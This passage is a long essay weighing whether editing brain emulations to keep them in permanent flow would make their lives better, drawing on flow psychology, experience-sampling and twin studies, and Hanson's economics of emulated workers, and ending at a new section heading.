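# Permanent flow as an edit to brain emulations: would it make their lives better?

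## What flow is and what the proposed edit would do

Flow is absorption in a task in which control feels effortless and the activity is rewarding in itself. Athletes call it being in the zone. A whole-brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has built one of a human. If people build them and put them to work, whoever runs an emulation will be able to edit its brain directly. One edit that looks kind is to keep the emulation in flow, either throughout its working hours or permanently. Whether that would be good for the emulation depends on what flow consists of and how much of it would remain after the edit.

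### From climbers and surgeons to a definition

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi came to the subject by watching painters during his doctoral research. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *What's in a game?*, he noticed that they sank into something like a trance when a picture was going well, and lost interest in it once it was done. Psychologists at the time saw the finished picture as the reward, which didn't explain this behaviour. For *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety* (1975), he and his graduate students studied chess players, rock climbers, dancers and surgeons. Only surgery counted as productive work; he studied play because he hoped to learn how to make work more enjoyable. He first called what these people described "autotelic experience", from the Greek for self and goal, and got the word "flow" from one of the climbers, who was also a poet.

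*A framework for neurophysiological experiments on flow states* (Durcan, Holland and Bhattacharya, 2024) quotes some of the descriptions in the book. A climber spoke of "moving in harmony with something else", and a writer said that "it is really the fingers that are doing it and not the brain". But only nine of thirty climbers reported the state consistently, and one told the researchers, "I just don't feel that."

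Researchers later settled on a list of nine components of flow. Three are conditions for it. The person has to feel that the task stretches her skills without exceeding them (the challenge-skill balance), and she needs a clear goal and immediate feedback on each action. The other six describe what flow feels like. For a climber, for example, action and awareness merge, so that she no longer watches herself climb. Her concentration narrows to the rock. She feels in control, her sense of time changes, she stops being self-conscious, and the climb seems worth doing for its own sake.

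Wojtasiński, Tużnik and colleagues (2025) recount in *The flow experience* that critics objected to such a list because it mixes causes with effects. A questionnaire built on all nine components counts clear goals and quick feedback towards the score, so a bored worker with a well-organised job can score fairly high. A group led by Peifer cut the list to perceived challenge-skill balance, absorption and enjoyment. A group led by Norsworthy removed the conditions for flow and kept absorption, effortless control and intrinsic reward, partly because people can experience flow in an engrossing conversation, where they may perceive no challenge. Durcan and colleagues similarly define flow as "an intrinsically rewarding state of absorption in a task in which control feels effortless".

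Wojtasiński and colleagues tested whether Norsworthy's three parts of flow occur together. They had 140 people follow a red disc with a mouse cursor along a path that looked random, over twenty trials, after adjusting the cursor's size to match the difficulty to each person's skill. Ratings of absorption, effortless control and reward rose and fell together closely enough to count as one state. That state was only loosely connected to flow as a lasting trait, since people who said they generally enter flow easily reported only slightly more of it during the task, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.26. Because the researchers matched the task to everyone's skill, the study doesn't show whether the three parts would stay together in someone whose task was far too easy.

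The difference between these definitions matters for anyone who wants to edit a brain. Under the older list, an emulation blissfully absorbed in a trivial chore is not in flow, because the challenge is missing. Under the newer definition it might be, and experiments would have to test whether a brain can have the whole experience without a fitting challenge. But even the newer, shorter definition includes the words "in a task", so contentment with nothing to be absorbed in does not qualify.

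The three classic conditions may also be too few. Durcan and colleagues add freedom to choose the activity, confidence, skill, and finding the activity interesting or important. Csikszentmihalyi's interviewees mostly had all of these, since they were experts in pursuits they had chosen. Laboratory volunteers who play Tetris for about twelve minutes mostly lack them, and Durcan and colleagues suspect that some flow experiments have therefore measured something else. An emulation that wakes up in a job someone else assigned could be more like these volunteers than like Csikszentmihalyi's interviewees.

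### Emulation and its present state

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides making an emulation into three steps. Researchers first record the activity of the living brain to learn how its cells behave. After the subject dies, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices, and trace each cell and connection through the stack to produce a wiring diagram called a connectome. Finally, they build a computer model with the same wiring, tune it until its activity matches the recordings, and connect it to a real or virtual body.

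An emulation has to produce the right behaviour by the right internal process. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model that matches only the outputs a simulation, and give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up, while an emulation would look for the memory. The distinction matters for flow because a simulation of a contented craftsman could describe his absorption perfectly without experiencing it. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* similarly argues that thoughts, memory and emotional tone also matter in a copy of a mind, and that nobody can fully check those by watching what the copy does. The case for giving emulations flow assumes that a faithful emulation would feel something, which is an open question.

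In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes many things that an owner could do to a brain emulation but not to a living worker. A copy starts out with exactly the memories and habits of the original, then diverges. It can run a thousand times faster than a human brain, at roughly a thousand times the cost. Storage is cheap enough for an emulation to save itself every five minutes of its own time, so someone can reset it to a saved version, erasing everything it has learned and felt since. Editing is harder because brains are complex and poorly understood, and Hanson expects only a limited set of useful tweaks.

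Real emulation is still far from this. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete connectomes for a worm with about 300 neurons and for the fruit fly. In mice and humans, the largest volumes mapped at the level of single connections are about a cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked 104 neurons in the human sample. No method yet records more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with each cell distinguishable. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly, but its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more limited. About 140,000 simplified neurons steer the fly, separately trained controllers move its legs, and learning, hormones and internal state are largely missing. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), from the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант —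 Наука, explains that the underlying brain model gives every neuron the same firing threshold because nobody can measure thresholds cell by cell. Biologists at the University of Washington then trained a system with a worm's connectome to walk a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, so a walking fly is weak evidence of a working fly brain. A Stanford project plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts that this is feasible. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that a true human emulation is a few decades away.

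Most brain models leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling (by dopamine, for instance) that changes how whole circuits respond. An edit meant to make work more absorbing or rewarding would very likely have to act on it. Models that give every neuron the same firing threshold also leave out the small differences between brains that might make one person more prone to flow than another.

### Why work would fill an emulation's life

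Hanson expects emulations to be poor because workers would become cheap to manufacture. If an emulated accountant earns far more than it costs to rent the computer she runs on, somebody can profit by starting another copy of her. The copies compete for work, which lowers the wage, and copying stays profitable until the wage is little more than the cost of the hardware. Hanson estimates that by the time employers can choose among a thousand scanned people and a thousand useful tweaks, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the hardware cost. He calls such wages Malthusian, after the economist who argued that population grows until incomes fall to subsistence.

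This kind of poverty need not be painful. Hanson's emulations do not go hungry or fall ill, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. But they are short of time, because an hour off uses as much hardware as an hour of work and earns nothing. He guesses that they would work about twelve hours of each subjective day.

Short-lived copies further raise the share of waking time spent working. Hanson expects most of the work to be done by "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close, many after a single hour-long task. If an accountant is awake for sixteen hours, works for twelve of them and sends out ten spurs for an hour each, together they are awake for twenty-six hours and work for twenty-two. A spur that ends after its task spends its whole separate existence on the job, so if the job is miserable, nothing else in that existence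 makes up for it.

This scenario rests on assumptions that one can reject. Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He concedes that strong global limits on copying could keep wages up, but thinks they would be hard to enforce. In 2016 he also assumed that other kinds of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. Ten years later that looks doubtful, and if it is wrong, emulations may have much less work to do. But if the scenario holds, most experience in the world would be of working, and how work feels would matter more than almost anything else about how people live.

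### The case for making all work feel like flow

*Does life flow towards flow?*, a post on Hanson's blog, connects the two subjects. It ranks flow among the best states of mind a human can hope for and notes that most jobs don't produce it. It argues that if flow-prone people are the ideal employees Csikszentmihalyi describes, employers would copy them most and they would dominate the workforce, at least at first. The post offers only a hope that in the long run the creatures best at the work will not find life unpleasant, but a defender of editing can argue for more than that.

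If wages fall to subsistence, emulations won't have long hours of leisure, and the realistic choice is between work that feels like drudgery and work that feels like a good climb. Some people already enjoy their work that much because of their temperament and because their jobs happen to suit them, and the makers of an emulation can change both. A person in flow is alert, skilled and closely attentive to what she is doing, so the edit would not amount to drugging the workforce. Employers would have little reason to object if absorbed people work well. The poet who supplied the word "flow" told Csikszentmihalyi's team that "the purpose of the flow is to keep on flowing". On this view, a worker who could have flow all day has no reason to settle for an occasional hour of it, and withholding the edit would leave perhaps billions of copies bored for the sake of a naturalness that does none of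 them any good.

### Four versions of the proposal

To "make all work feel like that" could mean several things, and the argument above is better for some of them than for others. Selection copies people who already enter flow easily, without changing their brains. Task matching also leaves the brain alone, but adjusts the work so that it keeps producing flow. A proneness edit changes the brain so that it enters flow more easily, though flow still depends on the task. A state lock, the literal form of permanent flow, holds the brain in a flow-like state whatever the task.

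| Version | What changes | Challenge-skill balance | Clear goals and immediate feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which people employers copy | Still needed; the job may or may not supply it | Still needed; the job may or may not supply them |
| Task matching | The work | Still needed; the employer supplies it | Still needed; the employer builds them in |
| Proneness edit | The brain | Still needed, within wider limits | Still needed, though weaker ones may do |
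| State lock | The brain | Makes no difference | Make no difference |

An emulated accountant might close the books for a chain of shops every month. Most of her job is matching invoices to payments, which bores her. Sometimes two totals disagree, and she searches the ledgers for the error and doesn't notice the afternoon passing. This search meets all three classic conditions for flow: she wants the totals to agree, she sees the difference shrink with each correction, and the problem is just within her ability. Matching invoices also has a goal and feedback, but it doesn't challenge her.

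Under selection, she is the accountant who got absorbed most often when her employer tried out fifty of them. Her flow still comes and goes as it always did, and invoices still bore her, though perhaps a little less than they would bore the other forty-nine. An employer who chose her by questionnaire could easily have picked the wrong person, because general proneness to flow only weakly predicted flow in the Polish tracking task. Watching the candidates do the actual work would be safer.

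With task matching, a scheduler sends her the discrepancies, giving her harder ones as she improves, and shows her a running total. Csikszentmihalyi says in *Flow* that games and sports are designed the same way, with rules that demand skill, set goals, give feedback and make control possible. Somebody or something still has to match the invoices, so task matching may only shift the dull work elsewhere. A commenter under the blog post suggested an easier method: save an emulation on a day when it did brilliantly and boot that copy at the start of every shift. The accountant would then arrive each morning rested and sharp, and yesterday's puzzle would challenge her again because she wouldn't remember solving it.

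An edit to flow proneness, if it turned out to be among Hanson's feasible tweaks, would help her become absorbed in the invoices themselves. The editor might widen the range of difficulty that absorbs her or strengthen the small satisfaction she gets from each match. Either way, her absorption would still depend on the work. If her instructions contradicted each other or the ledger stopped responding, her absorption would break, and she could tell from this that something was wrong.

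The state lock removes that signal. She feels absorbed, in control and content during the hunt, while doing the invoices and in front of an empty page. When the totals are out by a million, she still feels in control, although she has no control of the accounts. The definition of a lock does not determine whether she goes on working competently. In front of the empty page she has no task to be absorbed in, so by the short definition she is not in flow, even though it feels like flow to her.

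There is no sharp line between the two brain edits. If the threshold for absorption keeps dropping, the accountant will lose herself in invoices, then in sorting paper clips, then in columns of random digits. At some point the task no longer contributes to her absorption, and the proneness edit has become a state lock. Her employer could test for this by giving her a ledger that makes no sense and seeing whether she is still happily working on it at lunchtime.

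## Whether flow feels good, and when

The accountant who is still working on the senseless ledger at lunchtime looks happy, and if asked that evening, she might say she had been happy. Neither is conclusive evidence of how she felt while she was working. An emulation in permanent flow would always be absorbed in this way, so the case for the edit depends on how flow feels as it happens. Psychologists have some evidence about this, much of it from people who carried pagers and recorded how they felt when the pagers went off.

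### How experience sampling works

Psychologists use experience sampling to record how people feel during the day, by signalling them at random times. This avoids some of the problems with asking people at the end of the week how they felt at work, when they have forgotten most of it and may report what they think work ought to feel like. Each participant carries a pager or a programmed watch, usually for a week. The researchers divide the day into blocks of about two hours and set one signal at a random moment in each, so participants can't prepare for a signal or pick out the interesting moments. At each signal, the participant writes in a booklet where she is, what she is doing and thinking about, and who is with her. She then rates her state of mind on numerical scales, for instance from unhappy to happy. Csikszentmihalyi's Chicago laboratory collected 70,000 pages of such reports from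 about 2,300 people, according to *Finding Flow*.

In the early studies, people rated how many challenges they saw at that moment and how many skills they were using. A report counted as flow when both ratings were above the person's own average for the week. Csikszentmihalyi admits in *Flow* that this rule is liberal. A third of all reports passed it, and he guesses that fewer than one in a hundred would pass a rule demanding the highest levels of both. The rule also compares each person only with herself. Someone who has a dreary week still has above-average moments in it, while an emulation in permanent flow could not score above her own average all the time. So these studies can show which moments in a life come closest to flow, but not how much flow the life contains.

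### The paradox of work

Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989), in *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, followed 78 adult workers for a week in this way to find out whether the quality of their experience depended more on being in flow or on whether they were at work or at leisure. Flow mattered more on every measure except relaxation and motivation, and the great majority of flow came at work. Yet the workers were more motivated during leisure, however good or bad it was.

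In *Flow*, Csikszentmihalyi reports a study of the same kind, with over a hundred full-time workers and more than 4,800 reports. When people were actually working as the pager went off, 54 per cent of their reports met the rule for flow. When they were reading, watching television, seeing friends or eating out, only 18 per cent did. Over half of the leisure reports were below average on both challenge and skill, a condition he calls apathy, compared with 16 per cent of the reports from work. Even blue-collar workers were in flow more than twice as often on the job as off it. But people also reported whether they wished they had been doing something else, and they wished this much more at work than at leisure, even when they were in flow.

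These workers wanted to be somewhere else even when they were in flow by Csikszentmihalyi's own criterion, which weakens the case for giving emulations flow.

Csikszentmihalyi's explanation is that people ignore what they feel and rely on a cultural stereotype of work as an imposition. He adds that they see their effort as serving someone else's goals, so his explanation is partly about choice. Engeser and Baumann (2014), in *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*, are reluctant to accept that people answered from a stereotype. If people did that for one question in the booklet, researchers have less reason to trust their other answers.

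Csikszentmihalyi rejects the possibility that people can't stand high levels of challenge all day. He points to the farmers of Pont Trentaz in the Alps, who work longer hours than most Americans, don't wish to be doing something else, and fill their free time with demanding hobbies. But villagers who disliked that life have probably moved away, so those who remain are weak evidence about everyone else.

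The paradox could also come from the researchers' measurements. Most jobs demand effort and skill whether or not anyone is absorbed in them, so the rule may have picked out demanding moments, which people may well want to escape. The question about doing something else is also flawed because a person can enjoy her work and still prefer an evening with someone she loves. Engeser and Baumann therefore measured flow directly, with ten statements about its components. They signalled 100 employees seven times a day for a week, and the employees answered 92 per cent of the signals. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7. "Tension" means stress, worry, nervousness and annoyance, which Engeser and Baumann call negative activation.

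| Activity | Flow | Happiness | Tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 5.28 | 4.92 | 3.01 |
| Active leisure (friends, sport, reading, hobbies) | 5.20 | 5.45 | 2.45 |
| Passive leisure (television, resting) | 4.33 | 5.24 | 2.34 |
| Obligations (housework, travel, errands) | 4.71 | 4.97 | 2.91 |

Work still produced the most flow, but only slightly more than active leisure. People were happier and calmer in both kinds of leisure than at work. They reported more flow and more happiness when gardening, painting or making music than in any kind of work. A worker who wishes she were at home with her piano may therefore be right about how she feels. This seems to me the best explanation of the paradox, because it doesn't require people to be wrong about what they enjoy. However, Engeser and Baumann took the preference for leisure from earlier studies and didn't test whether the people who felt worst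 at work most wanted to leave.

Engeser and Baumann also asked how much was at stake, with statements such as "I must not make any mistakes here". Stakes were higher at work than elsewhere, and higher stakes went with more flow and less happiness. Once they allowed for stakes, work no longer produced more flow than active leisure. The fear of getting a job wrong may be part of what makes it absorbing. A discrepancy of a million pounds would probably hold the accountant's attention better than one of ten pence, but she might enjoy working on it less. An employer who matched tasks to workers by absorption alone could put them under more pressure.

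### Mood during flow

*If We Are So Rich, Why Aren't We Happy?* (Csikszentmihalyi, 1999), published ten years after his pager study with LeFevre, says that people in flow are not necessarily happy, because they are too involved in the task to reflect on how they feel, and "being happy would be a distraction." They report only afterwards that they had been in as good a state as a person can feel. In a 2002 essay, the psychologist Martin Seligman went further and claimed that during flow "there is neither thought nor feeling".

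But some of Csikszentmihalyi's own evidence suggests that flow does feel good while it is happening. In the same essay he quotes a former poet laureate of the United States, who said that while writing he was "completely enraptured" and sometimes had to get up because the excitement was too great. In *Flow*, Csikszentmihalyi also reports that people felt happier, more cheerful and more satisfied when challenge and skill were both high.

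The pager may account for some of this disagreement. A beep interrupts the participant's absorption, so by the time she finds her pen she is recalling how she felt a few seconds earlier. If the good feeling arrives as soon as flow stops, she will record it as a feeling she had during flow. The rule for counting flow also includes many moments of mild involvement, when people have plenty of attention left to notice their mood. Experience sampling is much better than asking people days later, but it can't measure deep flow without ending it.

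Taken at face value, the sampling data show a modest connection between flow and happiness. Engeser and Baumann compared each person's reports with her own average and found a correlation of 0.31, so flow and happiness shared about a tenth of their variation. Flow correlated much more strongly, at 0.59, with what they call positive activation, which covers feeling energetic, wide awake and highly motivated.

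Challenge may contribute little to the happiness. Pursuit of Happiness' *Comprehensive review of each key study* describes a study by Moneta and Csikszentmihalyi (1996) in which people enjoyed activities more when they felt skilled, while feeling challenged apparently made little difference. Undemanding situations can also be pleasant. Csikszentmihalyi and Hunter (2003) sampled the moods of 828 American teenagers, a figure given in the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*. Pursuit of Happiness reports that the teenagers were less happy than average during school activities and happier than average during leisure, including passive leisure. The German employees watching television had the least flow of the four groups in the table, but were happier than they were at work. If an editor only wanted an emulation to feel happy, confidence and undemanding leisure might work better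 than permanent flow.

Concentration may feel good whether or not the task is hard. Macmillan's *Work and Life Satisfaction* describes a study by Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010), who found that people's minds wandered 47 per cent of the time and that they were happier on average when their minds stayed on what they were doing. Unhappiness may also make it harder to concentrate, so this doesn't show that keeping someone's attention on her work would make her happier. But it fits the idea that absorption is the pleasant part of flow, and a state lock would supply absorption.

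### Are flow-prone people better off?

Even if single moments of flow feel only slightly better than other moments, people who have many of them might have better lives. People who say they enter flow easily report fewer symptoms of depression and burnout, but it is hard to tell whether flow protects them or whether they had luckier genes or upbringings.

Swedish researchers have used twins to separate these possibilities. Mosing, Butkovic and Ullén (2018), in *Can flow experiences be protective of work-related depressive symptoms and burnout?*, gave questionnaires to about 10,000 twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half. If one twin's proneness to flow predicts the other twin's symptoms better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, genes probably explain part of the link. The same researchers report in *Twin analysis of the association between flow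 proneness and work-related depressive symptoms* that genes explain about a third of the differences between people in each of flow proneness, depressive symptoms and emotional exhaustion. Genes also contributed substantially to the link between flow and these problems. Experiences that the twins did not share explained some of the link too, so flow may have an effect of its own.

*Can flow proneness be protective against mental and cardiovascular health problems?* (Gaston, Ullén and colleagues, 2024) used diagnoses from Swedish hospital and clinic records instead of self-reported symptoms. It studied 9,361 twins who had reported in 2012 or 2013 how often they experienced flow at work, during chores and in leisure. Each extra point on the flow scale was associated with a 16 per cent lower risk of a depression diagnosis. The standard deviation was 3.2 points, so someone one standard deviation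 above average had a roughly 43 per cent lower risk than an average scorer.

Much of that difference seems to come from temperament. People high in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and to feel angry or low, reported less flow and received more diagnoses. When Gaston and colleagues compared people with the same level of neuroticism, the reduction per point fell from 16 per cent to 6 per cent, which is about 18 per cent per standard deviation. The reduction per point was similar, at 7 per cent, when they left out everyone diagnosed with depression before 2012. Earlier depression making flow rarer is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

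They then compared identical twins with each other. The twin with more flow had a 16 per cent lower risk of depression per point of flow, the same as in the whole sample, and a 13 per cent lower risk after they adjusted for neuroticism. Because identical twins share their genes and family background, these may explain less of the link with depression than the 2018 study suggested. But only 97 pairs differed in the way this comparison needs, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between 5 and 26 per cent. The estimate for anxiety was similar, but was not statistically significant after they adjusted for neuroticism.

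One identical twin may also have had a serious illness or a bad marriage that the other didn't, and either could make flow rarer and depression more likely. The comparison within pairs also used diagnoses from before the questionnaire, so in some pairs the depression may have come first. I think the studies make it fairly plausible that flow protects against depression, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

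How much of the link comes from temperament matters a good deal to an employer of emulations. An employer who selects flow-prone people to copy also copies their calmer dispositions, so the copies would tend to have better mental health whether or not flow is the cause. A proneness edit leaves the rest of a person's temperament alone, so it would bring only the benefit that flow itself causes. The twin data are even weaker evidence about a state lock, because all the twins went in and out of flow in the ordinary way.

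### If the reward comes afterwards

If Csikszentmihalyi is right that people mostly feel the happiness of flow once it is over, permanent flow would remove most of that happiness. A climber reaches the top, sits down and realises how good the last three hours were. An emulation under a state lock never leaves flow, so she has no such moment. She could think about her past few hours while still in flow, but looking back with satisfaction requires thinking about herself, and one component of flow is that people stop doing that.

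Some emulations would miss the satisfaction that follows flow even without any edit to their brains. A spur that ends with its hour-long task may spend the whole hour in ordinary flow and never feel that satisfaction. Resetting is less drastic. An accountant who enjoys a few minutes of satisfaction before her employer restores her to that morning's saved version has still felt it, although she won't remember it.

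How much is lost depends on what follows flow, which might be a good mood that lasts into the evening. Engeser and Baumann expected to find one, and checked whether flow at work predicted happiness at the next signal. It did at first, but the effect disappeared once they controlled for happiness at the earlier signal and flow at the later one. The signals came about two hours apart, and the employees went from work to leisure between two signals only 130 times, so Engeser and Baumann could have missed a brief or slight improvement in mood. Still, they found no sign of a large benefit that a worker in permanent flow would lose.

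The climber might instead be making a judgement when she thinks afterwards, "That was wonderful." If she is right, the climb was already wonderful while she was on the rock, and it would have been just as good for her if she had never thought about it again. If she is wrong, perhaps because her pleasure at having succeeded makes her remember the effort as better than it was, then flow was never as good as its reputation. That reputation comes almost entirely from people describing flow after it had ended. The argument from looking back therefore weakens the best-known evidence that permanent flow would be wonderful, though it does not prove that it would be worthless.

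It also suggests adding five minutes of rest after each hour-long task, which would raise the hardware bill by only about 8 per cent and give even a spur time to look back on what it had done. This is an argument for flow with breaks. An editor who still wanted permanent flow could try to add the satisfied mood directly to the absorption, but that would be a new, artificial pleasure, and nobody knows whether a brain could sustain both states at once.

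### A good feeling that goes unnoticed

Defenders of flow can reply that Csikszentmihalyi and Seligman confuse having a feeling with noticing it. Someone can be tense for weeks and realise it only when the tension lifts. Pleasure might likewise be a quality of the whole experience of flow that the person is too absorbed to notice.

The philosopher Daniel Haybron's theory of happiness supports this reply. In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), he argues that happiness is a person's overall emotional condition, made up of cheerfulness, engagement and attunement. Engagement runs from boredom and listlessness to energy, interest and flow. Attunement means being calm and at ease rather than anxious. On this account, someone in flow can be happy in one important respect even though she would not describe herself as feeling anything.

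The sampling data fit this fairly well. Flow was only loosely related to feeling happy and satisfied but closely related to feeling energetic and wide awake, which is roughly what Haybron means by engagement. The questionnaires may account for part of the closer relationship, since a person who says she is concentrating will naturally also say she is wide awake.

Csikszentmihalyi describes chess players who stand up after a game and discover that they have splitting headaches. If unnoticed pleasure made the game good for them, it seems that the unnoticed headache should have made it worse. Flow could then hide people's suffering from them, which would be a serious defect in a permanent state. A defender might reply that the headache wasn't part of a player's experience until he stood up, whereas the absorption was there all along. That may be true, but the player's report can't establish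 it, because he noticed neither at the time.

Emulation would allow a better experiment than the pager. Researchers could copy the accountant at fifty moments during a morning's work, interrupt each copy and ask how she had been feeling, while the original worked on undisturbed. Each copy would still be describing the moment before the interruption, but researchers wouldn't have to rely on her memory of the whole morning. To go beyond reports, they would need to know which brain activity makes an experience pleasant.

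In Haybron's account, engagement is only one part of happiness, so the account is less favourable to permanent flow than it first appears. At work, the German employees had plenty of flow but also the most tension of the four groups in the table. An edit that increased absorption without reducing worry could leave an emulation fully engaged but never at ease.

### What would make flow good for an emulation

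If welfare is measured by how a life feels, flow benefits an emulation only if it feels good while it is happening, whether or not she notices the feeling. If absorption is pleasant in itself, a state lock could give her a very good life by this standard, even if she had no real task. But if Seligman's remark about "neither thought nor feeling" is literally true, the lock would do no more for her than dreamless sleep. The correlations between flow and mood make the literal reading unlikely, but they are too modest to show that permanent flow would be better than a pleasant mixture of work and rest.

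Seligman doesn't base the value of flow on how it feels. He distinguishes a pleasant life from a good one, in which people use their greatest strengths and so spend more time in flow, and he says a good life need not contain any positive emotion. As evidence he cites Chris Peterson's questionnaire study of 150 volunteers, in which those who pursued engagement or meaning were more satisfied with their lives, while the amount of pleasure made no difference. But life satisfaction is a judgement people make when they stop and look back. An emulation in permanent flow would never stop to make that judgement, so the study can't show that constant engagement would be good for them.

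If engagement is valuable in its own right, the case for the edit depends heavily on what engagement is. Haybron treats it as an emotional condition, which an editor could in principle produce directly. Seligman means the actual use of a person's abilities. In *Eudaemonia, the Good Life* (2004), he gives the example of a woman who packed bags in a supermarket and disliked it. Her greatest strength was dealing with people, so she tried to make each customer's few minutes with her the social high point of their day, and time began to pass quickly for her. Her flow came from what she was doing, without any change to her brain. In the same talk, he predicts drugs for pleasure but thinks an interesting drug for flow is unlikely.

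Csikszentmihalyi likewise thinks that well-being from a drug lacks something essential, the knowledge that one brought it about oneself. Task matching could give the accountant real flow by either psychologist's standard. A proneness edit might too, as long as she still has to find the missing money herself. She could feel just as absorbed under a state lock without using any ability, and then the feeling alone would have to justify the edit.

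## How far flow depends on challenge

Matching invoices bores the accountant, supposedly because it is too easy for her. If flow needs real difficulty, anyone who wants to keep an emulation in flow has to keep supplying difficult work. If the accountant only has to believe that she might fail, an editor could give her that belief without changing the work.

### From a channel to quadrants

Csikszentmihalyi's first model of flow, from 1975, is a diagram with skill along the bottom and challenge up the side. Flow occupies a diagonal band, the flow channel, where the two match. People above the channel face more than they can handle and feel anxious, while people below it face too little challenge for their skill and feel bored. The channel runs from low skill and challenge to high, so a beginner on a nursery slope and an expert on a cliff can both be in flow.

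People's reports didn't always fit the diagram. Rosas, Padilla-Zea and Burgos (2025), in *Modelling the Balance Axiom in Flow Theory*, mention one person who felt excited when the model put her in the boredom zone, and another who felt slightly bored when it put him in the anxiety zone. In 1988 Csikszentmihalyi replaced the channel with four quadrants. Flow now required both challenge and skill to be above average, as in the pager studies, while low levels of both meant apathy. A later version has eight sectors, including arousal, control and worry, but an analysis by Novak and Hoffman, cited by Rosas and colleagues, suggests that the choice between four and eight is arbitrary.

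The two models differ on whether an editor could produce flow by making someone less skilled. Suppose someone weakened the accountant's arithmetic until matching invoices became hard for her. Under the channel model, she could now be in flow, so impairing her would have solved the problem of dull work. Under the quadrant model, she could not at first, because she would also have to feel highly skilled. But "highly" is relative to her own average, which would drop after a few weeks of poorer work, so some of that work could then count as flow.

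Barthelmäs and Keller (2021), in *Antecedents, Boundary Conditions and Consequences of Flow*, reject the "above average" rule because they think its assumptions are problematic. They return to the original idea that flow depends on a fit between skill and demands, and add that the person must also value the activity. On their model, an accountant who doesn't care whether the totals agree won't become absorbed in checking them, even if the task matches their skill perfectly.

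Engeser and Rheinberg (2008), in *Flow, performance and moderators of challenge-skill balance*, describe several studies in which people in the boredom quadrant, whose skills exceeded the challenge, felt about as good as people in the flow quadrant. Csikszentmihalyi eventually renamed the boredom quadrant "relaxation".

### How strong the link is

Fong and colleagues pooled 28 studies in 2015 and found a moderate correlation between flow and the balance of challenge and skill. Balance, clear goals and a sense of control were among the more reliable predictors of flow. The correlation with balance was weaker in studies that used experience sampling. According to Durcan and colleagues, it was more than twice as high in leisure as in work or education, which suggests that employers would have limited success in producing flow by adjusting difficulty. Some individual studies found even weaker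 correlations. Rosas and colleagues cite one by Shin with a correlation of 0.206, which means that balance and flow shared about 4 per cent of their variation.

Correlations like these also can't show which way the influence runs, since someone who is already absorbed may conclude that the task suits her. Keller and Bless (2008), in *Flow and regulatory compatibility*, therefore controlled the difficulty themselves. Volunteers played a game like Tetris that was far too easy, far too hard, or continually adjusted to how well they were doing. The adaptive game produced more flow, so a fit between skill and demands can cause it. The effect was strongest in people who habitually act instead of brooding.

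*Time flies when you're having flow* reports a similar result from a game experiment. Players reported the most flow and the least negative emotion at medium challenge. Players of the medium version also perceived 50-second intervals as shorter than players of the easy and hard versions did, so the evidence doesn't rest entirely on people's descriptions of their own absorption.

Baumann, Lürig and Engeser (2016), in *Flow and enjoyment beyond skill-demand balance*, point out that earlier experiments had compared a balance of skill and challenge only with strong overload and strong boredom. Games that are impossible to lose or impossible to survive prevent flow, but this doesn't show that an exact match produces more flow than a task that is slightly too easy. Most jobs probably lie between these extremes.

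### When balance matters less

Engeser and Rheinberg suspected that the importance of balance between skill and challenge depends on how serious the consequences of failure would be. Someone whose skill only just matches a task can easily fail at it. That risk is exciting in a computer game but may be frightening before an exam, and she may then become absorbed only if she is comfortably more skilled than the task requires.

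Researchers compared flow in three activities. A week before a compulsory exam, 246 psychology students worked on a statistics problem for ten minutes and then rated their flow. Sixty people played Pac-Man, knowing that their scores had no consequences, and 61 students rated their flow an hour into a voluntary French class. Everyone also rated the demands of the activity from 1 (too low) through 5 (just right) to 9 (too high). The table groups people by this rating and gives each group's average flow on a scale from 1 to 7, with the number of people in brackets.

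| Activity | Demands too low (1–4) | Just right (5) | Too high (6–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 5.0 (41) | 5.1 (114) | 3.9 (91) |
| Pac-Man, first medium round | 5.1 (15) | 5.3 (25) | 3.9 (20) |
| Pac-Man, second medium round | 4.9 (22) | 5.9 (17) | 5.0 (21) |
| French, first measurement | 4.2 (9) | 4.5 (30) | 3.7 (22) |

The statistics students who found the problem too easy reported almost as much flow as those who found it just right. Their flow depended mainly on how skilled they felt, which fits neither the channel model nor the quadrant model. The balance between challenge and skill mattered more in Pac-Man. Average flow was 4.7 and 5.2 in the two medium rounds, but 3.8 when Engeser and Rheinberg made the game very easy and 3.1 when they made it very hard.

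The same pattern appeared within each activity. Flow peaked most clearly at a "just right" level of challenge among people who felt little was at stake, although in Pac-Man and French this was true only at the first of two measurements. Among the statistics students, those most afraid of failing also showed no such peak.

However, only 11 of the 246 statistics students rated the demands below 4, so nearly everyone in the "too low" column found the problem just a little easy. The study can't show that people stay absorbed in work as easy as matching invoices.

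An emulation's job could easily resemble the exam more than the game. If her employer can replace her with a fresh copy after one bad mistake, a task she may well fail will frighten her, so task matching would have to give her work somewhat easier than her skill allows. An editor could instead reduce her fear of failure, which would be a proneness edit. She might then enjoy closely matched work that currently makes her nervous. But the edit might also make her less careful, since that fear is probably one reason she checks the figures twice.

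### Challenge as uncertainty

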